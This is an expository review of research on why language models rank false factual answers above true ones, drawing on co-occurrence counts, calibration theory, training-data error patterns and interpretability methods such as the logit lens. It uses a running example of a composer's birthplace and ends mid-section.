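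Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested four open models of the GPT-Neo and GPT-J families on LAMA, a 2019 set of fill-in-the-blank facts. They also counted how often words appeared in the same documents of the models' training text. In 38% of the errors by GPT-J, the largest model, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the true answer did. For example, it gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London, which appeared with his name in 246 documents, instead of Detroit, which appeared with it in 19. Kang and Choi tested the models both as released and after fine-tuning on LAMA, and their table of errors does not specify which version of GPT-J it covers.

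The share of such errors rose from 0% where the true answer was most strongly linked to the subject to 95% where the link was weakest. Much of this rise is automatic. When the true answer is the word that occurs most often with the subject, no false answer can occur with it more often, and when the true answer never occurs with the subject, almost any other word will occur with it more often. The overall share of 38% is more informative, and it leaves most of the errors unexplained.

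It also points to a different mistake from the one Liu and colleagues describe. A model that ignores the subject would give the same common city for every composer, whereas a model that picks words associated with the subject may be ignoring the relation. If Marrant studied, worked and died in Vienna, her name would appear with Vienna more often than with Graz, and a model could answer "Vienna" for that reason. The London example fits both explanations, since London is also a common birthplace.

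Such associations are often useful. When Kang and Choi limited the candidates to answers for the relation in question, choosing the one that appeared most often with the subject gave the right answer for about 60% of the LAMA facts, about as good as GPT-J. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that co-occurrence statistics help with straightforward questions, but that models tend to learn them instead of factual associations they could use in reasoning. Its experiments covered only fine-tuning existing models on new facts.

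### Knowledge overshadowing

When a model ignores the subject or the relation in a prompt, one part of the prompt outweighs another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this pattern "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. For example, when asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, the post-trained Qwen-Chat named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, because "machine learning" overshadowed "African".

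Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, tried to predict how often this happens. They trained models from scratch on artificial sentences made of random tokens. Each set of sentences shared most of its tokens. In m of the sentences, a distinctive token or phrase went with a common answer, and in n of them, a different one went with a rare answer. They measured

R = P(common answer given a rare prompt) ÷ P(common answer given a common prompt)

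R is 0 when the model never gives the common answer to a rare prompt, and 1 when the distinctive words make no difference. Zhang and colleagues found that R rose linearly with the logarithms of the ratio m/n, the length of the prompt relative to its distinctive part, and the size of the model. Each doubling of m/n therefore added the same amount to R. The fitted law also predicted error rates in models fine-tuned on invented facts, with an average relative error of 8%.

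The law can't hold at every ratio. If R were 0.2 at 5 to 1 and 0.4 at 25 to 1 (invented figures), it would reach 1 at 3,125 to 1 and exceed 1 at higher ratios, which makes no sense for a measure of this kind. The tested ratios stop at 100 to 1, so the shoe example lies outside the range. The main text also doesn't specify whether n stayed fixed as the ratio grew. If the number of rare sentences fell, the models had fewer chances to learn them, and the result would not separate the effect of competition from the effect of rarity.

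Limited capacity is an unlikely explanation for these errors. The training text had 19.6 million tokens according to the paper's description, or 1.96 million according to a table, and models with billions of parameters have plenty of room for either. Zhang and colleagues trained each model until it converged, but the average loss can level off while the loss on a few rare sentences is still high, as in the shoe calculation. That would explain the errors, though the paper does not test it.

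The finding that overshadowing increases with model size is harder to accept as a general rule. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger base models did better on rare facts, and Liu and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 base models answered more PopQA questions correctly. The comparison behind the finding also combined several model families, such as Pythia, Mistral and Llama, so the models differed in more than size. Real text also gives a large model many more chances to learn that names matter than random tokens do. Results on real questions should count for more when judging a real base model. However, Zhang and colleagues checked the open model OLMo against its training text and reported that frequent knowledge tended to overshadow rarer knowledge there too.

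When Zhang and colleagues asked the post-trained GPT-4o how likely a dead cat in Schrödinger's box was to be alive, it answered 0%. When they surrounded the word "dead" with a longer description of the box, it answered 50%. Someone who gets "Vienna" from a long question about Marrant could therefore test whether length matters by asking a shorter one, in which her name makes up more of the text.

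### Testing for a default answer

The simplest test for this cause is to change the subject and see whether the same wrong answer comes back. The earlier swap of subjects measured how often the true answer appeared by chance, and the same runs can be used to track the false one:

1. Replace Marrant with about 20 composers of similar popularity and apparent origin who were born in neither Vienna nor Graz, and keep everything else in the prompt the same.
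2. Record how often Vienna ranks first, and its average probability.
3. Divide Vienna's probability for Marrant by that average, as in KaRR, and do the same for Graz.
4. Find the model's commonest answer for the relation by asking about many composers and counting its top answers.

Liu and colleagues found that 1,000 questions per category from EntityQuestions gave a list of frequent answers similar to the one from the full set, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85. They use such lists to choose which false answers their training method, PretrainRL, makes less likely. Counting birthplaces in Wikidata is an easier substitute, but the most common cities in a database may differ from those in a body of text.

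Suppose that Vienna has a probability of 0.34 for Marrant and an average of 0.31 for the other composers. The ratio is about 1.1, so her name has almost no effect on Vienna's probability. If the ratio for Graz is 8.5, as in the earlier example, the model seems to connect Marrant with that city, but not strongly enough to overcome its usual answer. The other combinations suggest different causes:

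| Ratio for Vienna | Ratio for Graz | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | Well above 1 | The model has some evidence of the fact, but its default answer outweighs it |
| About 1 | About 1 | The fact may be missing, and the default answer fills the gap |
| Well above 1 | Well above 1 | The model associates the name with both cities |
| Well above 1 | About 1 | The model has learned a false or unrelated link, or confuses Marrant with someone else |

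If Vienna's ratio is high, the next step is to keep Marrant and change the relation, for example to where she studied or where she died. If Vienna ranks first every time, the model probably associates it with her name, and the question probably has little effect on the ranking.

These comparisons can identify a default answer, but they can't prove that the frequency of Vienna in the training text kept the model from learning about Graz. Researchers could test this by adapting Chang and colleagues' method. They would resume training from a checkpoint, insert a fixed number of sentences about an invented composer born in Graz, and vary the number of sentences that place other invented composers in Vienna, while keeping the total amount of training the same. If the probability of Graz after the Graz composer's name fell as the number of Vienna sentences rose, the common answer would have displaced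 the rare one.

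## Why predicting text well can still favour a false answer

When common answers displace a rare one, the model has learned the rare fact poorly. But a false answer can also rank first in a model that fits its training text well. The text may not determine the answer, so the model has to divide its probability among several candidates, or the text may favour a false one.

### From judging statements to producing them

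In a mathematical study of uncertainty, Kalai and colleagues ask how often a base model fitted to error-free text would still produce errors. They compare writing statements with the easier task of judging whether statements are valid. A model that wrote only valid statements could also be used to judge validity, so where judging is hard, the model must also make errors when it writes.

The comparison takes three steps:

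1. Divide all plausible statements into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E, or how often a randomly sampled output is an error.
2. Build a classification test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the training text, and half are errors drawn at random from E.
3. Use the language model as the classifier. It accepts a statement if its probability for that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Call its share of mistakes on the test err_iiv.

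Kalai and colleagues then prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does.

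The inequality follows from the two mistakes the classifier can make, which are accepting errors and rejecting valid text. Every error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a tenth of all errors, the model must give them at least a tenth of its probability. If it rejects a tenth of the training text for falling below that threshold, then a tenth of the model's output, give or take δ, must also fall below it. Valid statements below the threshold have a probability of at most 1/|E| each, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, and the rest of what falls below is errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up only half of the test.

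This reasoning applies to any program that assigns probabilities to text, whether or not it works token by token. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the idea that false answers come mainly from prompts that force a model to finish a sentence it should not have started.

### Birthdays seen once

To get an actual error rate from the inequality, one needs facts that no classifier could judge. Birthdays are close to ideal, because nothing about a name indicates a date. In Kalai and colleagues' model of such arbitrary facts, each question has one correct answer, picked at random, and the training text gives either that answer or "I don't know". They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

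err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N.

The singleton rate matters because it can be used to estimate how often people missing from the text will come up, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the statements in a large sample concern people who appear only once, then about a fifth of any further statements will concern people who haven't appeared at all. The bound counts errors about these missing people, so it would still hold even if a model learned every once-seen birthday perfectly.

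Suppose that the text contains 100 million statements of birthdays and that 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is then 0.20. The bound subtracts 2/364, or about 0.0055, and (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or about 0.0146, so a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18%. With only one million statements and the same singleton rate, the last term grows to about 0.118 and the bound falls to 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues leave out both subtracted terms when they summarise the result as errors on at least 20% of birthdays. They also prove that some calibrated model would come close to the bound, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in the larger example.

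The 20% is a share of statements, not people. If the other 80 million statements were all about one million celebrities, about 95% of the people in the text would appear only once, but the singleton rate would still be 20%. The error rate is also weighted by statements, so a question about Einstein's birthday counts in proportion to how often his birthday comes up. A quiz with one question per person could give a very different error rate.

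### Why the training loss rewards calibration

The bound is only useful if δ is small, and we can expect it to be small because of the training loss. Suppose that on a large set of questions a model gives the answer it ranks first a probability of 90%, but the training text continues with that answer only 60% of the time. If a single alternative takes the remaining probability, the average loss is 0.98. Lowering the 90% to 60% reduces the loss to 0.67, even though the model has learned nothing about any individual question.

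Kalai and colleagues make the same point for δ. They multiply every probability above the threshold by a common factor and rescale so that the total is still 1. The rate at which the loss changes as the factor moves away from 1 equals δ. If δ isn't zero, a simple adjustment would lower the loss, and training should make that adjustment as long as the network is flexible enough. This is a good reason to expect calibration, but it doesn't prove that any particular training run achieves it.

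The condition is also weak, because a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero even though it couldn't tell which statements were true. Calibration in the usual sense is stricter, since the model's probabilities have to match frequencies at every level. Base models often come close to that as well. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base models they tested were also well calibrated on whole answers when answering open questions directly.

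Calibration also explains why a base model rarely declines to answer. Text nearly always gives a date after "Her birthday is". A model that wrote "I don't know" for every unfamiliar name would differ sharply from the text, so both δ and the loss would be large.

### When the true answer comes second

The singleton bound concerns facts that the training text can't settle, while an outranked fact has left some trace in the model, but calibration connects the two. Suppose a calibrated model gives its first answer a probability of 30% and its second answer 20% on each of 100 questions. The first answer will be right on about 30 questions and the second on about 20. On those 20, a false answer ranks above the true one even though the model is calibrated. Swapping the two answers on all 100 questions would fix about 20 and break about 30, so a method that reorders the answers needs another signal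 to distinguish the 20 questions from the 30.

A model that has only a trace of a fact can still rank a false answer first. Suppose the text contains 15 composers born in Vienna for each one born in Graz. With no information about Marrant, a model would give Vienna 37% and Graz 2.4%. The model then learns a faint trace of her birthplace, Graz, which makes that city ten times as likely relative to every other city. Vienna still leads by 15 to 10, and the probabilities become 30% and 20%. These probabilities follow correctly from the evidence, and only stronger evidence would put Graz first.

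Kalai and colleagues' inequality gives only a very weak lower bound on errors in a case like this. With 364 wrong cities, the classifier accepts any answer the model gives a probability above about 0.27%, so it correctly accepts Graz. Even if it wrongly accepted Vienna and nine other cities, those would be under 3% of the wrong cities. The question would therefore raise the lower bound by less than three percentage points, although a sampled answer to it would be wrong 80% of the time. The inequality allows for such errors but doesn't predict them, and it doesn't cover how answers are ranked.

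A model can favour a false answer when the text settles a question but the model can't use the information. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", the model uses only "out of" both times, so it can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. A modern model that ignored a composer's name would fail for a similar reason, but it would be predicting the text poorly.

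### Whether such errors are inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue, contrary to several other writers, that a language model can avoid producing falsehoods by declining to answer when it is uncertain. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else, would make no errors. It would also be badly calibrated to ordinary text, so they conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models.

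Replying "I don't know" helps more when the model lacks a fact than when it has the fact but ranks it below a false answer. Kalai and colleagues propose tests that state a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one point. If a model gives Vienna a 30% probability, its expected score is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for answering Vienna and 0 for declining. Declining avoids the false answer, but the model still ranks the correct answer, Graz, second.

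Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, said in a talk that pretraining "provably encourages hallucinations". The proof shows that a calibrated model must make errors of a certain kind. The claim that pretraining produces calibrated models rests on the argument about the loss and on measurements. The singleton bound also assumes that answers are random and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where a fact has several wordings or the text contains mistakes. They make no such claim about answers that follow a pattern, which should be easier to guess. For example, a model can guess a composer's birthplace from her name and nationality far better than it can guess her birthday.

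The same four researchers have an article in Nature titled *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, according to a Georgia Tech announcement with the same title. The title reflects the other half of their argument, that tests with no credit for "I don't know" lead post-trained models to guess. The theorems described above come from the September 2025 preprint.

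Another criticism, from Krestnikov (2026) in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, is that an error rate set by the corpus does not explain why training would favour one answer over another that appears equally often in the same format. That question arises whenever the training text contains contradictions, but Kalai and colleagues assume it contains none.

### When the text repeats a falsehood

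A base model is calibrated to its training text. If a hundred websites in that text give Marrant's birthplace as Vienna and two articles correctly give Graz, a model that matches these frequencies assigns the wrong answer, Vienna, a probability of about 98%.

The best-known evidence that models reproduce popular falsehoods comes from TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Larger models generally did worse on it than smaller ones in the same family, although larger models do better on most tests. A model that is better at predicting human text will also be better at predicting the misconceptions in it.

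The finding describes models of that time, and later models differ from them. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces errors of this type, including misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so an assistant's score is weak evidence about its base model. More recent base models, whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout pretraining, don't show a simple decline with size, as the tests of surprising truths below show.

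Copied falsehoods probably account for only a small part of a base model's errors on ordinary trivia. If the training text consistently gave the same wrong answer, the model should usually be confident in it, and Huang and colleagues found few confident errors in the base version of Mistral-7B. However, their threshold for confidence was strict, so it would miss falsehoods that appear only somewhat more often than the truth in the training text. Copied falsehoods would also account for more of the errors on questions about popular myths.

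### Consistent and scattered errors

Krestnikov tested whether training favours the truth when a right and a wrong answer appear equally often in the text. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the text, a program introduced a different random mistake into each incorrect solution. In the other, the program applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type.

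His main measure is

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(error) over every error the program could have made)

A model that merely matched the frequencies in the text would score 50%. Many earlier experiments compared the correct solution with only one wrong one, which can make a model look better than it is. If a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.50 and each of ten wrong solutions 0.05, the correct solution is ten times as likely as any wrong one, even though the model has no preference for the truth.

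The table gives the average shares in percent. None of these models had any post-training.

| Parameters | Scattered errors, all counted | Scattered errors, one counted | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 48.8 |

At 86 million parameters, correct solutions received 59.0% of the probability when the errors were scattered. Counting only the error that appeared in the text raises this to 77.6%, which triples the apparent lead over 50%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the correct solutions. The correct solutions' share was slightly below 50% because the false ones were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. With lengths matched, the correct solutions' share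 was 46.7% to 49.3%.

Small models give some probability to strings that never occurred in training, so the smaller models' low shares against scattered errors don't mean that they preferred falsehoods. In a related experiment with no false rule in the text, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct solutions only 64.1% of the probability, compared with 99.7% for a model with 86 million.

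Krestnikov repeated the comparison with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct solutions' share was 54.5% to 56.8% against scattered errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against consistent ones, so the preference didn't grow with size. He also tried errors that looked varied but followed a pattern, with one digit of the problem determining the wrong answer. The correct solutions' share fell to about 43% to 45%. But the correct solution was still more probable than the wrong one that the pattern selected, with 65% of their combined probability in the 474-million-parameter model. The lower share could also mean that the models gave the correct solution less probability without giving more to the false system's answers.

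How errors are spread affects the ranking more than the small preference for the truth does. Suppose the hundred websites each named a different city as Marrant's birthplace while the two articles gave Graz. A model that only matched frequencies would give Graz about 2% and every other city about 1%, so Graz would rank first even though 98% of the statements were false. If all hundred websites copied the same mistake and named Vienna, Vienna would rank first with about 98%. The first case is the reverse of the Saint Basil example, in which the true answer's probability was split among several spellings.

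Krestnikov's other results fit this account. When 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, they preferred it in 90% of pairs. When the text contained four scattered errors for every correct solution, the correct one kept 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequencies alone.

These experiments are limited because their cleanest measurements all concern mathematics, where a correct solution follows rules that a model can learn from other problems. A birthplace follows no such rules, so a model may treat a true birthplace and a scattered false one as equally arbitrary. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs in which he replaced names consistently, for instance "France" with "Japan" everywhere, and the models ranked the original first in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs.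 He draws no conclusion about random replacements in Wikipedia text because he could not list every possible error.

One consistent false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, was an exception. In a separate series of experiments, the correct version got 55.6% against this rule at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it. He also withdrew his original theory that models favour whichever set of answers has the shorter description. In one of the experiments meant to support that theory, going from one false rule to two raised the share of pairs in which the model preferred the truth from 47% to 79%. But the total probability of the correct solutions barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the apparent gain came from splitting the errors between two rules.

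### What is true and what sounds true

Besides learning repeated claims, a model may learn a general sense of what true statements sound like. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tracks this in OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion), using only checkpoints from general pretraining, before any post-training.

The study's recognition test presents obvious worked examples, then a misleading claim such as "Frogs are reptiles", which sounds right but is false. The test uses 277 common misconceptions and 287 surprising truths. The checkpoints repeatedly switched between answering by truth and by plausibility.

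An arithmetic test in the same study shows how abrupt such switches can be. The answers to the worked examples run 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the answer to the last problem breaks the sequence. OLMo3-32B solved 81% of these problems after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ordinary question sets were stable throughout.

The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. A single further training step hardly changed the probabilities, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings on the arithmetic test without removing them. They suspect that general and shallow solutions compete for limited capacity, and that the text a model has recently processed affects which one it uses. Larger models used the general solution more often across the study's tests, although they still switched between solutions on harder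 tasks. TruthfulQA found a different relation with size, but its questions and scoring method also differ.

A low score on these tests doesn't show that a checkpoint has lost the facts. Everything in the prompt, including the worked examples, fits both "mark what is true" and "mark what sounds true", so the switches may be changes in which rule a model follows. Someone with access to several late checkpoints could check this for Marrant by asking each one the open question. If Graz ranks first on one checkpoint and third on the next, the later one may still contain the fact, and it's worth running the same tests for that fact on both.

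### Training on text labelled false

Experiments on fine-tuning give reason to doubt that corrections in the training text undo popular falsehoods. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and Dubiński (2026) trained existing models on documents about invented claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The documents warned that the claims were false.

After training on documents that warned the claims were false, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B endorsed them 88.6% of the time on average, up from 2.5%. Documents without any warning raised the rate to 92.4%, so the warnings made little difference. *Negation Neglect* reports that the effect persisted even when a sentence calling the claim false came directly before and after every sentence that mentioned it. The effect also appeared in every other model tested, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1, and for claims labelled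 as fiction. But the models mostly learned correctly when the negation was part of the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold".

The training loss may explain this. When a document warns that a claim is a myth and then repeats it, the model is still trained to predict the words of the myth, and each update makes them more probable after the singer's name. In "did not win", by contrast, "not" is part of the sentence the model learns. The model could in principle learn to predict the myth only after a warning, but these results suggest that it mostly doesn't.

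*Believe It or Not* (2025) had found something similar. Labelling the training documents as false weakened the implanted beliefs only when the claims were egregious. The models understood the labels, since they easily recognised that the documents were false when asked directly. However, an instruction to pretend that the documents were true did prevent training from implanting the belief. That is hard to reconcile with the finding about fiction, unless an instruction to play a role works differently from a label on the text.

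These studies added claims to existing models through fine-tuning, and the names of the Qwen models in *Negation Neglect* normally refer to post-trained versions. The same percentages may not apply to pretraining, where corrections are scattered among trillions of other tokens and the true answer often appears as well. The mechanism suggested by the loss should still operate there. If it does, an article headed "Five myths about Ilse Marrant" that repeats the sentence "Marrant was born in Vienna" could make Vienna more probable, while "Marrant was born in Graz, not Vienna" should make Graz more probable. A search of the training text for the source of a false answer would therefore need to count articles that debunk it as well as those that assert it.

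## How the true answer loses inside the network

The model comes to rank the false answer, Vienna, above the true one, Graz, during a single pass through the network. Anyone with the weights of an open model can record the hidden states during that pass, or change them and see how the answer changes. Researchers have used both methods to find where in the network the true answer drops below the false one.

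### How a network recalls a fact

Every position in the prompt has its own hidden state, and each layer updates it by adding two outputs:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. In "The composer Ilse Marrant was born in", the model predicts the next word from the hidden state at the last word, "in", so attention has to carry information about Marrant from her name to that position.

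Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in two older base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. They used about 1,200 prompts for each model, all of which the model completed correctly, and found three steps:

1. In the early layers, mainly through the MLPs, the hidden state at the end of the subject's name gains information about the subject.
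2. Information about the relation, such as "was born in", reaches the last position.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the last position extracts the attribute that fits the relation from the subject's hidden state.

Geva and colleagues observed the first step by scoring every token in the vocabulary against the subject's hidden state, the same way the network scores tokens at its last layer. For the composer Ferruccio Busoni, the top tokens in GPT-J included "music", "piano" and "composition". In the upper layers of both GPT-J and GPT-2, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

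To study the other two steps, the researchers stopped the last position from reading certain earlier positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, but in earlier layers, so the last position receives the relation before the information about the subject. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2, the attention output of at least one layer, taken alone, scored the eventual answer above every other token. In these cases, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention has to select it from many associated words.

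Graz, Marrant's birthplace, could lose to Vienna at any of these steps. The early MLPs might add Vienna to her hidden state more strongly than Graz. The relation might be too weak at the last position to separate where she was born from where she worked. Or attention might extract Graz, but with too low a score to beat Vienna. These are guesses based on the mechanism, because Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers.

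The first step also differs between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found that in Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than the MLPs did. Much of the evidence on true answers ranked below false ones comes from Qwen models, so the 2023 account may not describe those models well.

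### Reading the layers in between

Researchers usually look for an answer partway through the network with the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It takes the step that turns the last hidden state into logits, which includes a rescaling, and applies it to the hidden state from an earlier layer:

logit lens at layer ℓ = output step(rescaled hidden state at layer ℓ)

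This can work because each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the middle layers tend to represent information much as the last one does. In GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, and later layers gave better guesses. For example, where a passage described GPT-3 as an "autoregressive" model, early guesses for that word included "enormous" and "massive".

The lens can miss information in the network. In another example, the prompt contained "when people say plasma" and then repeated the phrase. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the lens ranked the word first only in the very last layers. Before then, the network must have stored some information about the word in a form the lens could not detect.

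The logit lens can also show things that have little to do with the model's prediction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that in more than half of the layers of two base models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the last token of the input. In the base model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens, and its average token probabilities differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the average probabilities of a small and a large Pythia model differed from each other by 0.0068 bits.

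Their alternative, the tuned lens, first translates the hidden state:

tuned lens at layer ℓ = logit lens of (A × hidden state + b)

A is a table of numbers and b is a list of numbers, and each layer has its own A and b. Belrose and colleagues train them to make the result match the model's final output. Since the training doesn't use correct answers, the lens is unlikely to learn facts that the model lacks. The lens greatly reduces the bias, but because of this training, its readings at earlier layers may already include changes that the last layers usually make. If the last layers routinely raise the scores of common cities, a tuned lens might show Vienna's score rising before the model has raised it.

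Longer answers also tend to surface later in the network. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) applied the tuned lens to correct answers in two 32-layer models. Single-token answers first surfaced around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, while the first token of longer answers surfaced around layer 25 in both. "Mürzzuschlag" might therefore not have surfaced halfway through the network, even when the model goes on to produce it.

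### How often a losing answer is readable

Ruscio and Thompson measured how often a true answer that loses at the last layer can be read from an earlier layer. They tested eight main models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then repeated the experiments on five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion. They gave each model 500 PopQA questions and used another 1,500 to train their reading methods. They counted a failure whenever the recorded answer's first token did not have the highest logit among tokens containing a letter or digit.

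These results come from a corrected version of the paper. The original code rescaled the final hidden state twice, so the top token it computed matched the model's actual top token on only 16% to 88% of the prompts checked, depending on the model. After the correction, the two matched on 96% to 100%. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew an earlier claim that the true answer is too weak in some models and the false answer is too strong in others.

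For each failure, the true token counted as readable if its highest score between 40% and 90% of the way through the network beat the highest score of every alternative. The alternatives were the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question, such as other birthplaces. The scores came from the logit lens, a trained probe, or a variant of the tuned lens. This probe scores single tokens, unlike the probes that score whole answers.

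Across the main models, the true token was readable in 23% to 42% of failures with the logit lens, 33% to 43% with the tuned lens, and 27% to 31% with the probe. A control probe trained on random labels reached 10% to 15%, close to the 11% expected from picking one of nine candidates at random. The results for Qwen3 were similar.

The three methods often disagreed about which answers were readable. In the main models, all three found the answer readable in only 10% to 16% of failures, though this is still more than chance would produce. In the base Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the methods' separate rates were 36.0%, 42.5% and 30.2%, which would give an overlap of about 4.6% if the methods were independent. The actual overlap was 13.4%.

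Even these answers are not all cases of a known fact losing out. The true token counts as readable if it beats eight alternatives, which may not include the false answer that eventually wins. Graz could therefore count as readable even if Vienna, the false answer, were ahead of it in every layer. The probe may also have learned to prefer common answers, since a common city is the true answer more often than a rare one. The random-label control can't rule this out, because random labels would remove that pattern. Replacing Marrant's name with another composer's while keeping the same cities would show how much of the probe's success depends on Marrant.

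### The selection margin

At the last layer, the result depends on how far the true token's logit is from that of its strongest competitor. Ruscio and Thompson call the difference the selection margin:

M = logit of the true token − logit of its strongest competitor

The softmax divides both tokens' exponentiated logits by the same sum, so a margin of M makes the true token exp(M) times as probable as its competitor. When Graz had a probability of 0.17 and Vienna 0.34, the margin was ln 0.5, or about −0.69. At a margin of −1.2, the true token is about 30% as probable as its competitor (exp(−1.2) ≈ 0.30).

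The margin can be split into a part that the questions share and a part that depends on the particular question. Let h be the final hidden state after rescaling, and w the list of numbers belonging to a token. The token's logit, the sum of the entry-by-entry products, is written h·w. Ruscio and Thompson average h over all 500 questions, call the average h̄, and write each hidden state as h̄ + Δh. Each logit then becomes h̄·w + Δh·w, and subtracting the competitor's logit from the true token's gives

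M = (h̄·w_true − h̄·w_false) + (Δh·w_true − Δh·w_false)

The first bracket is the baseline margin, and the second is the part specific to the question. With invented numbers for Marrant, the calculation looks like this:

| | Baseline | Specific to the question | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graz (true) | 6.5 | 4.3 | 10.8 |
| Vienna | 9.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Graz minus Vienna | −2.5 | +1.3 | −1.2 |

The question raises Graz more than Vienna by a factor of exp(1.3), about 3.7, but the baseline favours Vienna by a factor of exp(2.5), about 12. Vienna therefore ends up 3.3 times as probable as Graz.

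The baseline favoured the winning false token in 67% to 82% of failures in the main models and 75% to 85% in Qwen3. The average baseline margin in the main models was between −1.05 and −2.03, which by itself would make the false token roughly three to eight times as probable as the true one. Some of this lead is a selection effect, because the competitor is chosen for its high total, and both parts of that total will tend to be high. But a baseline calculated from unrelated Wikipedia text also favoured the false token in most failures.

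Baseline logits were higher for more frequent tokens, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.57 in the main models. To test whether this advantage caused the errors, Ruscio and Thompson removed a hidden-state direction associated with token frequency. The true token then won in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures in the main models, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% after a random change of the same size. In Qwen3, it won in 0.7% to 1.1%, no more than after a random change.

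Frequent tokens in general are therefore not the main obstacle. Common answers could still displace rare ones, since Vienna's advantage may come from being a common birthplace of composers rather than a common word. The average h̄ covers all kinds of questions, from capitals to film directors, so a preference for Vienna among birthplaces is treated as specific to the question. Averaging over birthplace questions alone would move that preference into the baseline, where it could be measured.

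### Raising the true answer's score

Ruscio and Thompson next tested whether the true answer would win if it had as much support in the final hidden state as true answers have when the model succeeds. A token's logit is the length of its vector multiplied by how far the hidden state extends in that vector's direction. They call the second factor the answer's support. For each failure, they set the true answer's support to the median among the model's successes and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged.

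Suppose the length for Graz is 1.2 and its support is 9, so its logit is 10.8, as in the example. If the median support for successes is 11, the edit adds 2 to the support and the logit becomes 13.2. Vienna's logit also changes, because the two cities' arrows point partly in the same direction. If it rises by 0.3 for each unit of support added, it goes from 12.0 to 12.6, which leaves Graz ahead by 0.6.

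The edit fails if Vienna starts far enough ahead. From 13.0, it would rise to 13.6 and stay above Graz. Ruscio and Thompson calculate this remaining lead, the excess, before making the edit:

excess = competitor's logit + its change from the edit − true token's new logit

If the excess is positive, the original competitor still wins. If it is negative, the true token usually wins, but occasionally a third token does.

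All figures in the table are percentages except the number of failures. The last column shows how often the whole answer was correct when the model continued from the edited first step.

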